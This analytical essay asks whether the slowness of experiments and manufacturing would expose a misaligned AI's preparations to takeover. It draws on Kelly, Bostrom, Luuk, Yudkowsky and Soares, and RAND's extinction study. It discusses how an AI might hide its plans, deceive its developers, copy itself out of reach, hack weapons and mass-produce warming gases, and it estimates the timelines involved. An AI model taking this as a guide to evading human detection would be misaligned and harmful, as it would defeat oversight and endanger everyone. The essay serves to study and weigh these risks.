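# Whether physical experiments and manufacturing would give warning of a misaligned AI's preparations

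## The argument that physical preparation would be slow, visible and stoppable

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Philosophers and computer scientists such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that such a system could disempower or even kill humanity, especially if it were a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some critics accept much of this for the sake of argument but reply that an AI would need physical materials, equipment, laboratory results and probably factories to overpower people. They argue that getting these would take time, and that people would notice and stop it.

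In this debate, a physical bottleneck is a step that must happen in the material world (an experiment, a purchase, a construction project, a production run) and that faster thinking alone does not shorten. Preparation means everything an AI would have to do in the physical world before it could act against humans with nobody able to stop it. If the critics are right, physical bottlenecks give humanity a safety margin that nobody had to design, but people who count on that margin may get no warning if the critics are wrong.

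### Kelly on thinking and calendar time

A well-known source for the claim about time is *Thinkism*, an essay that Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer and co-founder of *Wired*, published on his blog, The Technium, in 2008. Kelly argues against the Singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human machines will design still smarter ones until every technical problem is solved in quick succession. He quotes a scenario from believers in the Singularity. Within hours of its appearance, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power, works out how to design artificial proteins and emails rush orders to a dozen commercial laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced devices. The AI relies on other people's routine services for the physical work, and the whole process takes less than a week.

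Kelly forecast that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI arrives. He thought the believers had confused intelligence with work, and he coined "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone, without experiments, can solve problems. He argued that no one could learn how a cell ages by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take what he called calendar time, meaning years, months, "or at least days". Similarly, he argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly also anticipated the reply that an AI could simulate the cell instead. He answered that a simulation can run fast, but someone must check it against real cells, which still takes calendar time. *The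 Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement in The Technium, adds that intelligence does not supply persistence or imagination by itself either.

Kelly's examples are curing cancer, extending life and achieving nuclear fusion, not a hostile machine. When he tells readers they can relax, he means that the Singularity will not arrive on schedule. He does not claim that anyone would be watching an AI's experiments or would intervene, and he accepts that a very capable AI would speed science up. His range of durations also reaches down to days, and an experiment that takes four days is a physical bottleneck that gives almost no warning. How far thought can replace experiments is a separate dispute, in which *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) puts the burden on those who expect a sudden leap to explain how the necessary tests could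 finish quickly.

### From slowness to intervention

Other people argued that humans would notice a dangerous AI and stop it. In 2016 an interviewer in Stockholm asked Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, about the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* quotes him as replying, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" He then described a race between people switching machines off and an AI moving itself to other machines, and dismissed it as the plot of a movie.

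Schmidt's 2016 question doesn't mention laboratories or factories. He assumed that people would notice early and that the off switch would work, though he described a race in which an AI might copy itself out of reach. By December 2024 he no longer took a working off switch for granted. As Fortune (2024) reported, he told ABC News that people should seriously consider unplugging a system once it can improve itself, and that they need to make sure the AI cannot counteract the attempt.

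Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued for intervening even earlier. In his book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", but "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote this as perhaps the most succinct version of the argument. Pinker's advice doesn't depend on anyone spotting a suspicious purchase, but it works only if the builders know what they are building. A company that believes its new model is a useful product won't realize it has the choice he describes.

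The most developed version of this argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They consider what would have to happen before extinction by a rogue AI became a realistic threat. AI systems depend on people for energy, raw materials, chips and networks, so they argue that a superintelligence could do without humans only if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres, cable-laying and the logistics connecting them all ran automatically. They expect this to take a long time because robotics lags well behind software, and they call each major step a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene. They accept that an AI could kill on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that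 kind, and the public could object. They also point out that "data centers do not build themselves", so people choose whether to add computing capacity.

Richards and colleagues mix a claim about motive with a claim about visibility. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, even if nobody is watching it. They give less support for the separate claim that people would recognise the checkpoints as they reached them. Although a fully automated economy would be conspicuous, people would be building it themselves, for profit or convenience, and no single step need look like a threat to them. Richards and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI could manipulate humans into building power plants or deploying weapons on its behalf, and they propose treating this like phishing, with training, software tools and better public understanding of AI. Those measures are sensible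 against today's scams, but about a superintelligence they say only that predicting its tactics yields no concrete countermeasures, which does not answer the objection.

### The checkpoints argument and the case against it

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, put these strands together as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They present it as a plausible reconstruction of a line of thought and do not attribute every premise to any one critic. In slightly shortened form it runs:

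1. A superintelligent AI could come to threaten humanity only by way of several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it at all, the surrender of control over the resources it needs, the development of a fully automated economy, the granting of access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut the AI down once it begins to pose a threat.
3. Whenever humans encounter a checkpoint, they have an opportunity to intervene.

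It follows that humans can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these points. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, particularly the word "encounter". A government that licenses an automated chip factory has encountered a checkpoint in the sense that it could have refused, but whether it had reason to refuse depends on what it knew.

In their reply, Swoboda and colleagues separate checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after. They have little hope for the later ones, because they think the argument underrates what a superintelligence could do. It could acquire resources without anyone's help by making money on financial markets. It could sway public opinion or impersonate people. It could break into military networks to gain access to weapons that nobody had granted it. It could also make itself hard to switch off by keeping copies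 of itself in many places, or by embedding itself so deeply in power grids and communications that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

They find the decision whether to build a superintelligence more promising, but see problems there too. Developers would have to recognise that they were about to create something dangerous, yet AI models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and the tools for explaining a model's inner workings can mislead. Rival developers would also have to hold back together. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

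The reply about later checkpoints rests largely on a definition. It defines a superintelligence as outperforming humans in virtually all domains, including persuasion and planning, and concludes that such a system would out-persuade and out-plan anyone trying to contain it. Trading, impersonation, hacking and copying also all happen on computers or between people. Swoboda and colleagues do not estimate how long an experiment, a delivery or a construction project would take, and an AI that had made a fortune on the stock market would still have to order its equipment and wait for it. Their objection gives good reason to doubt that people would notice and could respond, but it does not answer Kelly's point about calendar time. To settle that, somebody has to measure the physical steps, as analysts at the research organisation RAND have tried to do for several extinction scenarios.

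### Bostrom's covert preparation phase

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described how an AI might get past human observers. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises his takeover scenario in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. Second, the AI takes over the main work of improvement, and its abilities grow explosively. In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI settles on a long-term plan, behaves as its programmers would wish so that they do not shut it down, and escapes their control if it has to. The fourth phase, overt implementation, starts once the AI is so capable that it no longer needs to hide, and it may begin by killing the humans who could resist.

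In this scenario, the answer to Schmidt's question is that humans would notice, but only at a time the AI chose, when noticing would no longer help.

Bostrom's result depends on strong assumptions. He credits the AI with "superpowers" in strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity, meaning abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Assuming that an AI is better at strategy and deception than everyone else put together comes close to assuming that it can keep its secrets. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that the guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis wondered whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. Pleasant behaviour may also reassure programmers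 about an AI's motives, but it does not conceal physical evidence such as a building or a delivery.

Slow preparation would not necessarily deter a patient AI. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an entity that does not age can plan over spans that humans barely consider, and might well prefer a restrained, covert approach to a sudden strike. On this view, Kelly's calendar time delays the AI without exposing it. But each year of waiting is another in which an auditor, a defector or bad luck could expose the plan, or in which the AI's developers could replace it with a newer system.

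### Slow, noticed, acted on in time

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts people's reasons for their views on AI risk into chains of inference, records one that starts from physical constraints, infers that a fast takeover is impossible, and concludes that society will have time to observe, debate and respond. This chain combines three claims that people often state as one: preparations would be slow, people would notice them and understand what they were, and people would then act in time. The argument needs all three. Even a ten-year project gives no warning if nobody detects it, or if people detect it only on the day it is finished. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 51 percent.

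People can stop a preparation only if the warning time is longer than the response time. Warning time runs from when people recognise the preparation to when it would be complete. Response time is how long they then need to decide on and carry out a countermeasure. Suppose a project needs 24 months and investigators recognise it after 18. The warning time is six months, which is enough for a government that can respond in two months but not for one that needs eight. A preparation is therefore slow enough to stop if it takes longer than detection and response together, which could be weeks in one case and many years in another.

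Thinking faster does not make cell cultures grow or concrete set any faster. Scientific American quotes a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky reasoned that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds, and that by the time people had finished thinking that they should do something, it would be too late. This is a serious point when the outcome depends on who decides faster, but a culture that needs a week to grow would still need a week, even if the AI experienced some 19,000 years in that time.

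A threatened government may also see the danger but be unable to stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a human precedent for an AI takeover. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent, from 36 percent in 1970. The paper uses the case to warn that an AI might conspire with few detectable signs and then move quickly. But it also says that Allende could do little to keep the military from defecting. Earlier warning might therefore not have saved him.

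The speed of preparation is different from the speed of "takeoff", which Bostrom defined as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months to years, and slow if it took decades to centuries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the view that a gradual takeoff would bring warning signs, because weaker systems would transform the world first, and the reply that highly capable systems could get around apparent bottlenecks. It also describes a mixed case, in which abilities grow quickly inside laboratories while the wider economy hardly changes. Outsiders would then know little about what the systems could do until a developer decided to deploy them. Factories might still take as long to build as Kelly would expect, but the people in a position to notice them would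 not yet know that an AI existed that could set out to build one.

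## How far thinking can replace physical experiments

Kelly gave examples of questions that only experiments can answer, but he had no way to estimate how much time a better thinker would save. Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, proposes a way to estimate this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In his model, intelligence improves the choice of experiments but does not shorten them. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think this leaves out much of what intelligence can do, because a clever enough mind would also find ways to run experiments faster and get by with fewer of them.

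The two sides disagree about how many experiments a very intelligent system would still need and how long each would take. Neither believes that a mind running a thousand times faster would invent things a thousand times faster.

### Luuk's model

Luuk imagines an agent, either a person or an AI, with a pool of hypotheses, most of which would fail if tested. The agent picks and tests one hypothesis at a time, learning the result before it picks the next. Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it. Luuk defines intelligence narrowly, as skill in picking. If two systems have the same background knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose hypotheses pass their tests more often.

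A number between 0 and 1, written β (beta), stands for this skill. With probability β the agent goes straight to the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. A random pick can still succeed, and its chance of doing so is r, the share of the pool that is productive. The chance that any one pick is productive is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

On average the agent needs 1/π(β) tests to reach its next success. The advantage of a better chooser over a worse one is the ratio

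M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

Luuk uses β = 0.9 for a superintelligence and β = 0.1 for an ordinary agent. Suppose that 5 percent of the pool is productive. The superintelligence then picks a productive test with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905, so it needs 1.1 tests on average to find one. The ordinary agent's probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so it needs 6.9. If a test takes a week, the superintelligence gets its next productive result after about 8 days and the ordinary agent after about 48, so M is 6.2.

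If half the pool were productive, M would be only 1.7, because the ordinary agent's random picks would succeed half the time. If productive hypotheses were extremely rare, nearly all successes would come from deliberate picks, and M would approach 0.9/0.1, or 9. M cannot exceed 9, however large or confusing the pool is.

That ceiling is weaker evidence about real AI systems than it seems, because Luuk chose the 0.9 and the 0.1, and nobody has measured β for a human scientist. He also simulates a "naive" agent with β = 0.009, and if people were at that level, the ceiling would be 100. The model's other limit doesn't depend on these values. Even an agent that always picks correctly has to run one test for each discovery it needs, so nine discoveries at 100 days each take 900 days.

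### What the simulation adds

Luuk's simulation includes complications that the formula leaves out. The pool holds 100 real hypotheses and, in most scenarios, 300 or 900 useless ones. Agents can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and a discovery's value depends on which others they have already made. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and recorded how long the agents took to make every useful discovery within their reach. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test 100.

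Two of the scenarios also contain chokepoints, meaning steps that cannot proceed without authorisation or a scarce input that others control.

| Scenario | Known at the start | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time, ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Time, superintelligence (β = 0.9) | Time, perfect chooser (β = 1) | Superintelligence's speed-up over ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
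| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

All six speed-ups are below the ceiling of 9, and simple arithmetic nearly reproduces the main results. In the digital scenario, a perfect chooser needs 9.4 units, or about nine tests. An agent that picks well nine times in ten should need 9.4/0.9, or 10.4 units, and it took 10.5 in the simulation. An agent that picks well one time in ten should need 94 units but took 90.3, probably because a few of its random picks succeeded.

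The perfect chooser's 902 units in the physical scenario also amount to about nine tests. The gap between 902 and 9.4 therefore comes almost entirely from Luuk's decision to make a physical test a hundred times as long as a digital one. The slowness of experiments is an assumption of the simulation rather than a result. Under that assumption, a superintelligence that became a perfect chooser would save only 8 percent of its time.

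Luuk draws what he calls a fast-takeoff dilemma from the first two scenarios. Adding useless hypotheses raises the superintelligence's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent becomes much slower. The superintelligence's own time barely changes, from 12.2 units to 13.1. A large advantage appears only when the search is hard, and a hard search in the physical world means many slow tests. This is a fair warning against inferring a short schedule from a large advantage. But the fear of a misaligned AI requires only that the AI's own schedule be short. If people could finish a project in 22 weeks and an AI could finish it in 12, the AI's advantage would be modest, but people would still have very little time to notice.

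The small pool also makes the weakest agents look better than they would in a larger one. The theoretical maximum speed-up over an agent that picks almost entirely at random is 1,000, but the largest Luuk observed was 82.4, because a random agent can do no worse than test every hypothesis, and there were fewer than 1,000 of them. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10^33 potentially interesting drug-like molecules. Nobody can test that many, so skill in choosing would matter much more there than in his simulation.

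Luuk models chokepoints by adding an authorisation delay to ten hypotheses on which many others depend. The delay makes testing them take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. In the digital setting, the superintelligence then takes almost five times as long overall, and the ordinary agent takes 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that chokepoints work better against a superintelligence because it wastes so little time elsewhere.

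This is true only of proportions. The digital chokepoints delay the superintelligence by 41 units of time and the ordinary agent by about 56, while the physical ones delay them by 867 and 1,340. How long people have to react depends on the absolute delay, not the percentage. The delay also exists only because no agent in the simulation can get round a chokepoint. Luuk accepts that restricting an AI's access would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and use. He replies that the AI would have to find the flaw, gain the access needed to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and that whether it could do so depends on the system.

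Luuk limits his argument about slow experiments to cases where an AI needs new knowledge of the physical world. He accepts that slow experiments give little protection against an attack entirely through computers, or against an AI that already knows enough and lacks only access to something dangerous that people have built.

### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from experiments in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. They first concede that very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop would remain, so the whole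 trip would be only 2.5 times as fast.

But they think the comparison is too pessimistic, because thinking can also reduce the need for new experimental results. Earlier observations may already contain the answer. A good reasoner may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. It may test many things at once and untangle the confusing data afterwards, which is worthwhile if it can do the extra analysis easily. It may build equipment that speeds up all its later experiments. Or it may build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

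Engineers already replace some experiments with thinking. Software developers release imperfect programs and fix them later, because trying again is easy. The designers of a space probe get one launch, so they think much harder beforehand and give the probe general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth when they have a new idea.

Luuk anticipates several of these replies. He calls the fixed time per test his model's "strongest structural commitment" and grants that a superintelligence might invent better methods. He points out that someone would have to test a new method, since it is a hypothesis too. But he accepts that good instruments could make later tests much faster, and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

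Luuk is less convincing about combined tests. He argues that richer results would reduce the number of experiments by a constant factor, and that his bound already covers this because an agent that chooses perfectly runs close to the fewest experiments possible. But nine experiments is the minimum only if each one settles a single hypothesis. If the hypotheses were independent and each experiment settled three of them, three experiments would be enough, and an imperfect agent could finish sooner than Luuk's perfect one.

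Luuk's simulation requires an agent to confirm each hypothesis before building on it, but an accurate enough agent could skip some of those tests. An agent that is always right would need tests only to convince somebody else. Even an agent that is right 90 percent of the time could assume that its nine best guesses were all correct and build the finished device at once. If the guesses were independent, this would work about 39 percent of the time (0.9 to the ninth power), and the attempt might take as long as one test rather than nine.

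Luuk's definition of knowledge rules it out too, since the definition covers only what experiments have confirmed. He gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. That is the right standard for a scientific community, but an AI that wants a device to work doesn't have to convince one. Luuk argues more convincingly that an agent able to foresee the results of untested hypotheses has, in effect, been given the knowledge it was supposed to lack. Gambling is also less attractive to an AI that needs to stay hidden, because the gamble would fail 61 percent of the time and a failure might expose the AI.

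### Relativity and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most heavily on the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity. By their account, astronomers first tested it on new data eight years later, by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919. They say the wait didn't delay any real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. In their view, scientists insist on new observations largely to guard against hindsight and wishful thinking, and a better reasoner wouldn't need that safeguard.

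Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse, not eight. The eight-year figure fits only if one counts from 1911, when he used an earlier, incomplete version of his ideas to predict how far the sun would bend starlight. That prediction was about half the correct amount. Expeditions to the eclipses of 1912 and 1914 could have exposed the error, but rain and the outbreak of war prevented the observations.

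This history supports both sides. Einstein's finished theory doubled his predicted figure before any eclipse photograph had tested it, so he corrected his error by thinking, with old data on Mercury as a check. But a machine built in 1912 around his first prediction would have relied on a figure half the correct size, even though Einstein was as intelligent then as he was in 1915.

The Mercury data also took a long time to collect. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the anomaly in 1859, using observations that went back to the 1690s. Luuk makes a related point with Archimedes, who may have been as gifted as Einstein but lacked algebraic notation, calculus, accurate records of the planets and the nineteenth-century experiments on light. A better thinker can learn more from old data, but only if somebody has recorded the relevant facts. For a device unlike anything that exists,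 much of the relevant data may never have been collected.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilisation could have tested relativity in other ways, for instance by comparing clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day for anyone who already had spaceflight. A civilisation without spaceflight would first have to build the rocket, so much of the time saved on the experiment would be spent on constructing equipment.

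They also use satellites as an example of a design that works whichever theory is true. They say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. The real arrangement was slightly different. A test satellite launched in 1977 had an atomic clock with a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time at very nearly the rate Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched the correction on. The design spared them a second launch, but they still needed an experiment to choose the setting. It was also practical because it needed only two settings. A device designed for every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions would have to handle 1,024 cases.

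Their other historical case is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with a plan to read the complete sequence of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the sequencing came in a burst that ended with a working draft in June 2000, somewhat earlier than the final two years, when Yudkowsky and Soares say improved methods allowed the project to map most of the genome. The burst still supports their argument, because it shows how much people can speed up a slow step once they concentrate on it.

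The Human Genome Project finished 13 percent sooner than planned, and its planners had counted on better machines from the start. Researchers spent much of the 1990s on maps, equipment and methods, the kind of delay Luuk expects from any new technique. The project also left about 8 percent of the genome unread, much of it in highly repetitive stretches. Two decades of thinking about the shorter fragments did not fill these gaps, and researchers completed them only in 2022, with instruments that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

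### Rounds and the time per round

A simple formula shows where the two sides differ:

total time = number of rounds × time per round

A round is the set of tests a project can run at the same time before it needs the results to decide what to do next. In Luuk's simulation, each round contains one test and takes the same amount of time, so a more intelligent agent can save time only by wasting fewer rounds on bad guesses.

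Yudkowsky and Soares reply with ways to reduce both the number of rounds and the time per round. Reading the answer from old data, combining several questions in one test and building for every outcome all reduce the number of rounds. Quicker tests and better equipment reduce the time per round. Running tests in parallel removes rounds if the tests would otherwise have followed one another, and shortens a round if many quick tests replace a slow one.

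A hypothetical project has 12 rounds, each with a 30-day experiment followed by 20 days in which people interpret it and plan the next, so it takes 600 days. An AI that thinks instantly removes the 20 days and finishes in 360, which is the figure Kelly's argument about calendar time implies. If the AI also finds a way to manage with 4 rounds, it needs 120 days. If it then replaces the 30-day experiment with a 10-day one, it needs 40. Each of the last two improvements makes the project only three times as fast, but together they make it nine times as fast.

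The number of rounds is hard to reduce when each result determines what to test next. Suppose a project has three rounds of one experiment each, and each experiment has ten possible outcomes. To do all three rounds at once, an AI would have to run 10 versions of the second experiment and 100 of the third, for a total of 111 experiments instead of 3. Luuk notes that experiments on this scale require more resources and permissions. Running them all at once would save time, but it would also create more orders and deliveries that somebody could notice.

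Neither Luuk nor Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how many rounds any particular dangerous technology would take, so the formula does not settle their dispute. But it does show that evidence from laboratories that use strong AI would help, because they should need noticeably fewer or shorter rounds if thinking can largely replace experiments.

### Evidence from laboratories in 2026

So far, AI has sped up thinking more than testing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of how academic scientists use ChatGPT, points out that speeding up some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers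 and funders.

Even if ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them, each test may achieve more than before. If an AI reliably ranked the best idea first, a laboratory could ignore the rest and still make faster progress. In Luuk's terms, AI may be adding useless hypotheses, or raising β, or both, and the number of untested ideas does not show which.

Scientists use AI mostly for desk work. Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of research tasks least suited to AI, which includes most physical work.

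Anthropic's economists also modelled how much AI could raise research output. In their model, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubled with current AI abilities, and rose at most 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. They present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Statisticians and computer scientists do little laboratory work, so the limit is probably lower in fields such as biology, where physical work takes up a larger share of research time.

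One of the best-known AI results of 2026 came from a search through existing data. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found something reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, they identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes in about 21 hours, selected some 3,500 for a closer look and narrowed those to 20. One copy then noticed a regularly repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery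 is sparking controversy*.

This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that existing observations can hold undiscovered answers, though people had collected the DNA from oceans, soil and other habitats. The search did not reveal what the enzyme system does, and its function was still unknown in early October. Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory work, and their first experiments showed that cells copy the repeats into short RNA molecules. In terms of the formula, Claude had shortened the thinking before the first round, and the rounds were just beginning.

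How much of this was Claude's own reasoning is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he suggests that Anthropic may have trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, the 21 hours leave out years of other people's work. Otherwise, Claude searched for less than a day to reach a result that had taken a specialist group far longer.

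Protein design offers better evidence about whether calculation can replace tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an experiment in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing one from scratch has historically taken months per target. Claude worked autonomously in 48-hour sessions, choosing where to bind, running existing design software and screening the candidates. Much of the screening took place on computers, so calculation replaced work that might once have needed a laboratory.

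Drug companies have also used Claude alongside large batches of physical tests. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* reports that BigHat Biosciences, which has an automated laboratory, made and tested about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments in ten weeks. Testing them one after another, at a week each, would have taken more than 19 years. This counts heavily against the assumption in Luuk's simulation that tests run one at a time. At another company, Divergence Labs, Claude produced about 35,000 designs for an allergy treatment within a month. Early experiments found 3 that attached to the target molecule and 20 that pulled it off immune cells. The company now plans to combine the two functions in a single molecule, according to Inc. Russia. That molecule will also have to be tested, so producing thousands of designs at once did not remove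 the need for a second round.

Each round of experiments takes much longer when the result depends on a whole animal or a person. Inc. Russia also describes the founder of Mithril Medicine, who was its only employee and used Claude to organise work at 11 outside laboratories. He went from an idea for treating two rare muscle diseases to promising results in mice in less than 18 months, but trials in humans could begin no earlier than the end of 2028. Some of that delay comes from rules that protect patients, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to follow them, so it could skip the paperwork and the safety trials. But if its plan relied on an effect that takes months to develop in a living body, it would have to wait that long to learn whether the plan worked, or act without knowing.

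## How long laboratories, purchases and factories would take

How long an AI's preparation would take depends mostly on its plan. If the plan required no new knowledge, the AI could skip the experiments that delay drug companies, but it might still have to buy equipment, wait for deliveries or build factories. Critics who expect years of warning often picture an economy run by robots, while people who expect none tend to picture a cyberattack or a small laboratory. Both estimates can be right for the plans they assume.

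| Kind of plan | New physical work | What the AI would have to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing what exists, such as computer networks or weapons that governments own | Almost none | Access |
| Applying known science at small scale | One laboratory's worth of equipment and materials | Deliveries, skilled hands and a few rounds of tests |
| Developing new science | Experiments whose results nobody can yet predict | Many rounds, each at least as long as the process under study |
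| Mass production | Factories, power supply and raw materials | Construction, then production itself |
| Replacing the human economy with machines | Mines, power plants, chip factories and robots that run without people | Several generations of machines building machines |

The plans are listed roughly from shortest to longest, although a single difficult experiment can take longer than building a factory. A plan that combines several kinds of work takes at least as long as its slowest part.

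### RAND's three extinction scenarios

Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon tried to work out what an AI would physically need to kill everyone. RAND published the study in May 2025, and Vermeer describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could use each of three dangers commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) to leave no survivors. They did not ask whether an AI would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

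By that standard, nuclear weapons fall short. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive, because there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Disease came closer to meeting the standard, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether a pathogen was a likely extinction risk, but they did not rule it out.

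Ordinary climate change also falls short of causing extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND study at length, shows that the team considered mass production of these gases "a true extinction threat" that could falsify its hypothesis. The team also admitted that it was unclear what an AI would contribute to producing them.

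The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

An AI that lacked any one of them would fail, in their view. Control of physical systems and independence from maintainers are the two that could require years of building. Vermeer writes that an AI would have to hide its actions "long enough for it to succeed", but he does not say how long that would be. He does give a quantity for the warming gases, which can be converted into a length of time.

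### From tonnes to years

Vermeer estimates that "a few hundred megatons" of the gases would make the planet uninhabitable. A megaton is a million tonnes, so 300 million tonnes is a reasonable figure to work with. The closest existing industry makes the fluorinated gases in refrigerators and air conditioners, and its world output is on the order of one million tonnes a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

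300 million tonnes ÷ 1 million tonnes per year = 300 years

Both figures are rough. If the total were 200 million tonnes and output were two million a year, production would take 100 years. Under either estimate, an AI that took over every existing plant would still need generations, even if it could keep customers from complaining.

It would have to build more plants instead. Finishing in ten years would take thirty times today's capacity. Vermeer notes that people already make a greater mass of plastic every year, which shows that the chemical industry can operate on this scale. But world plastic output took some six decades to grow from about 2 million tonnes in 1950 to more than 300 million.

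If production could double every year, the same plan would take less than a decade, rather than the three centuries it would take with existing factories. Starting from one million tonnes in the first year, the total would reach 255 million after eight years and pass 300 million during the ninth. After six years the AI would have made only about a fifth of what it needed, but its plants would already be producing 32 times as much as the whole world does now. Most of the disagreement about mass production is over whether such growth is possible.

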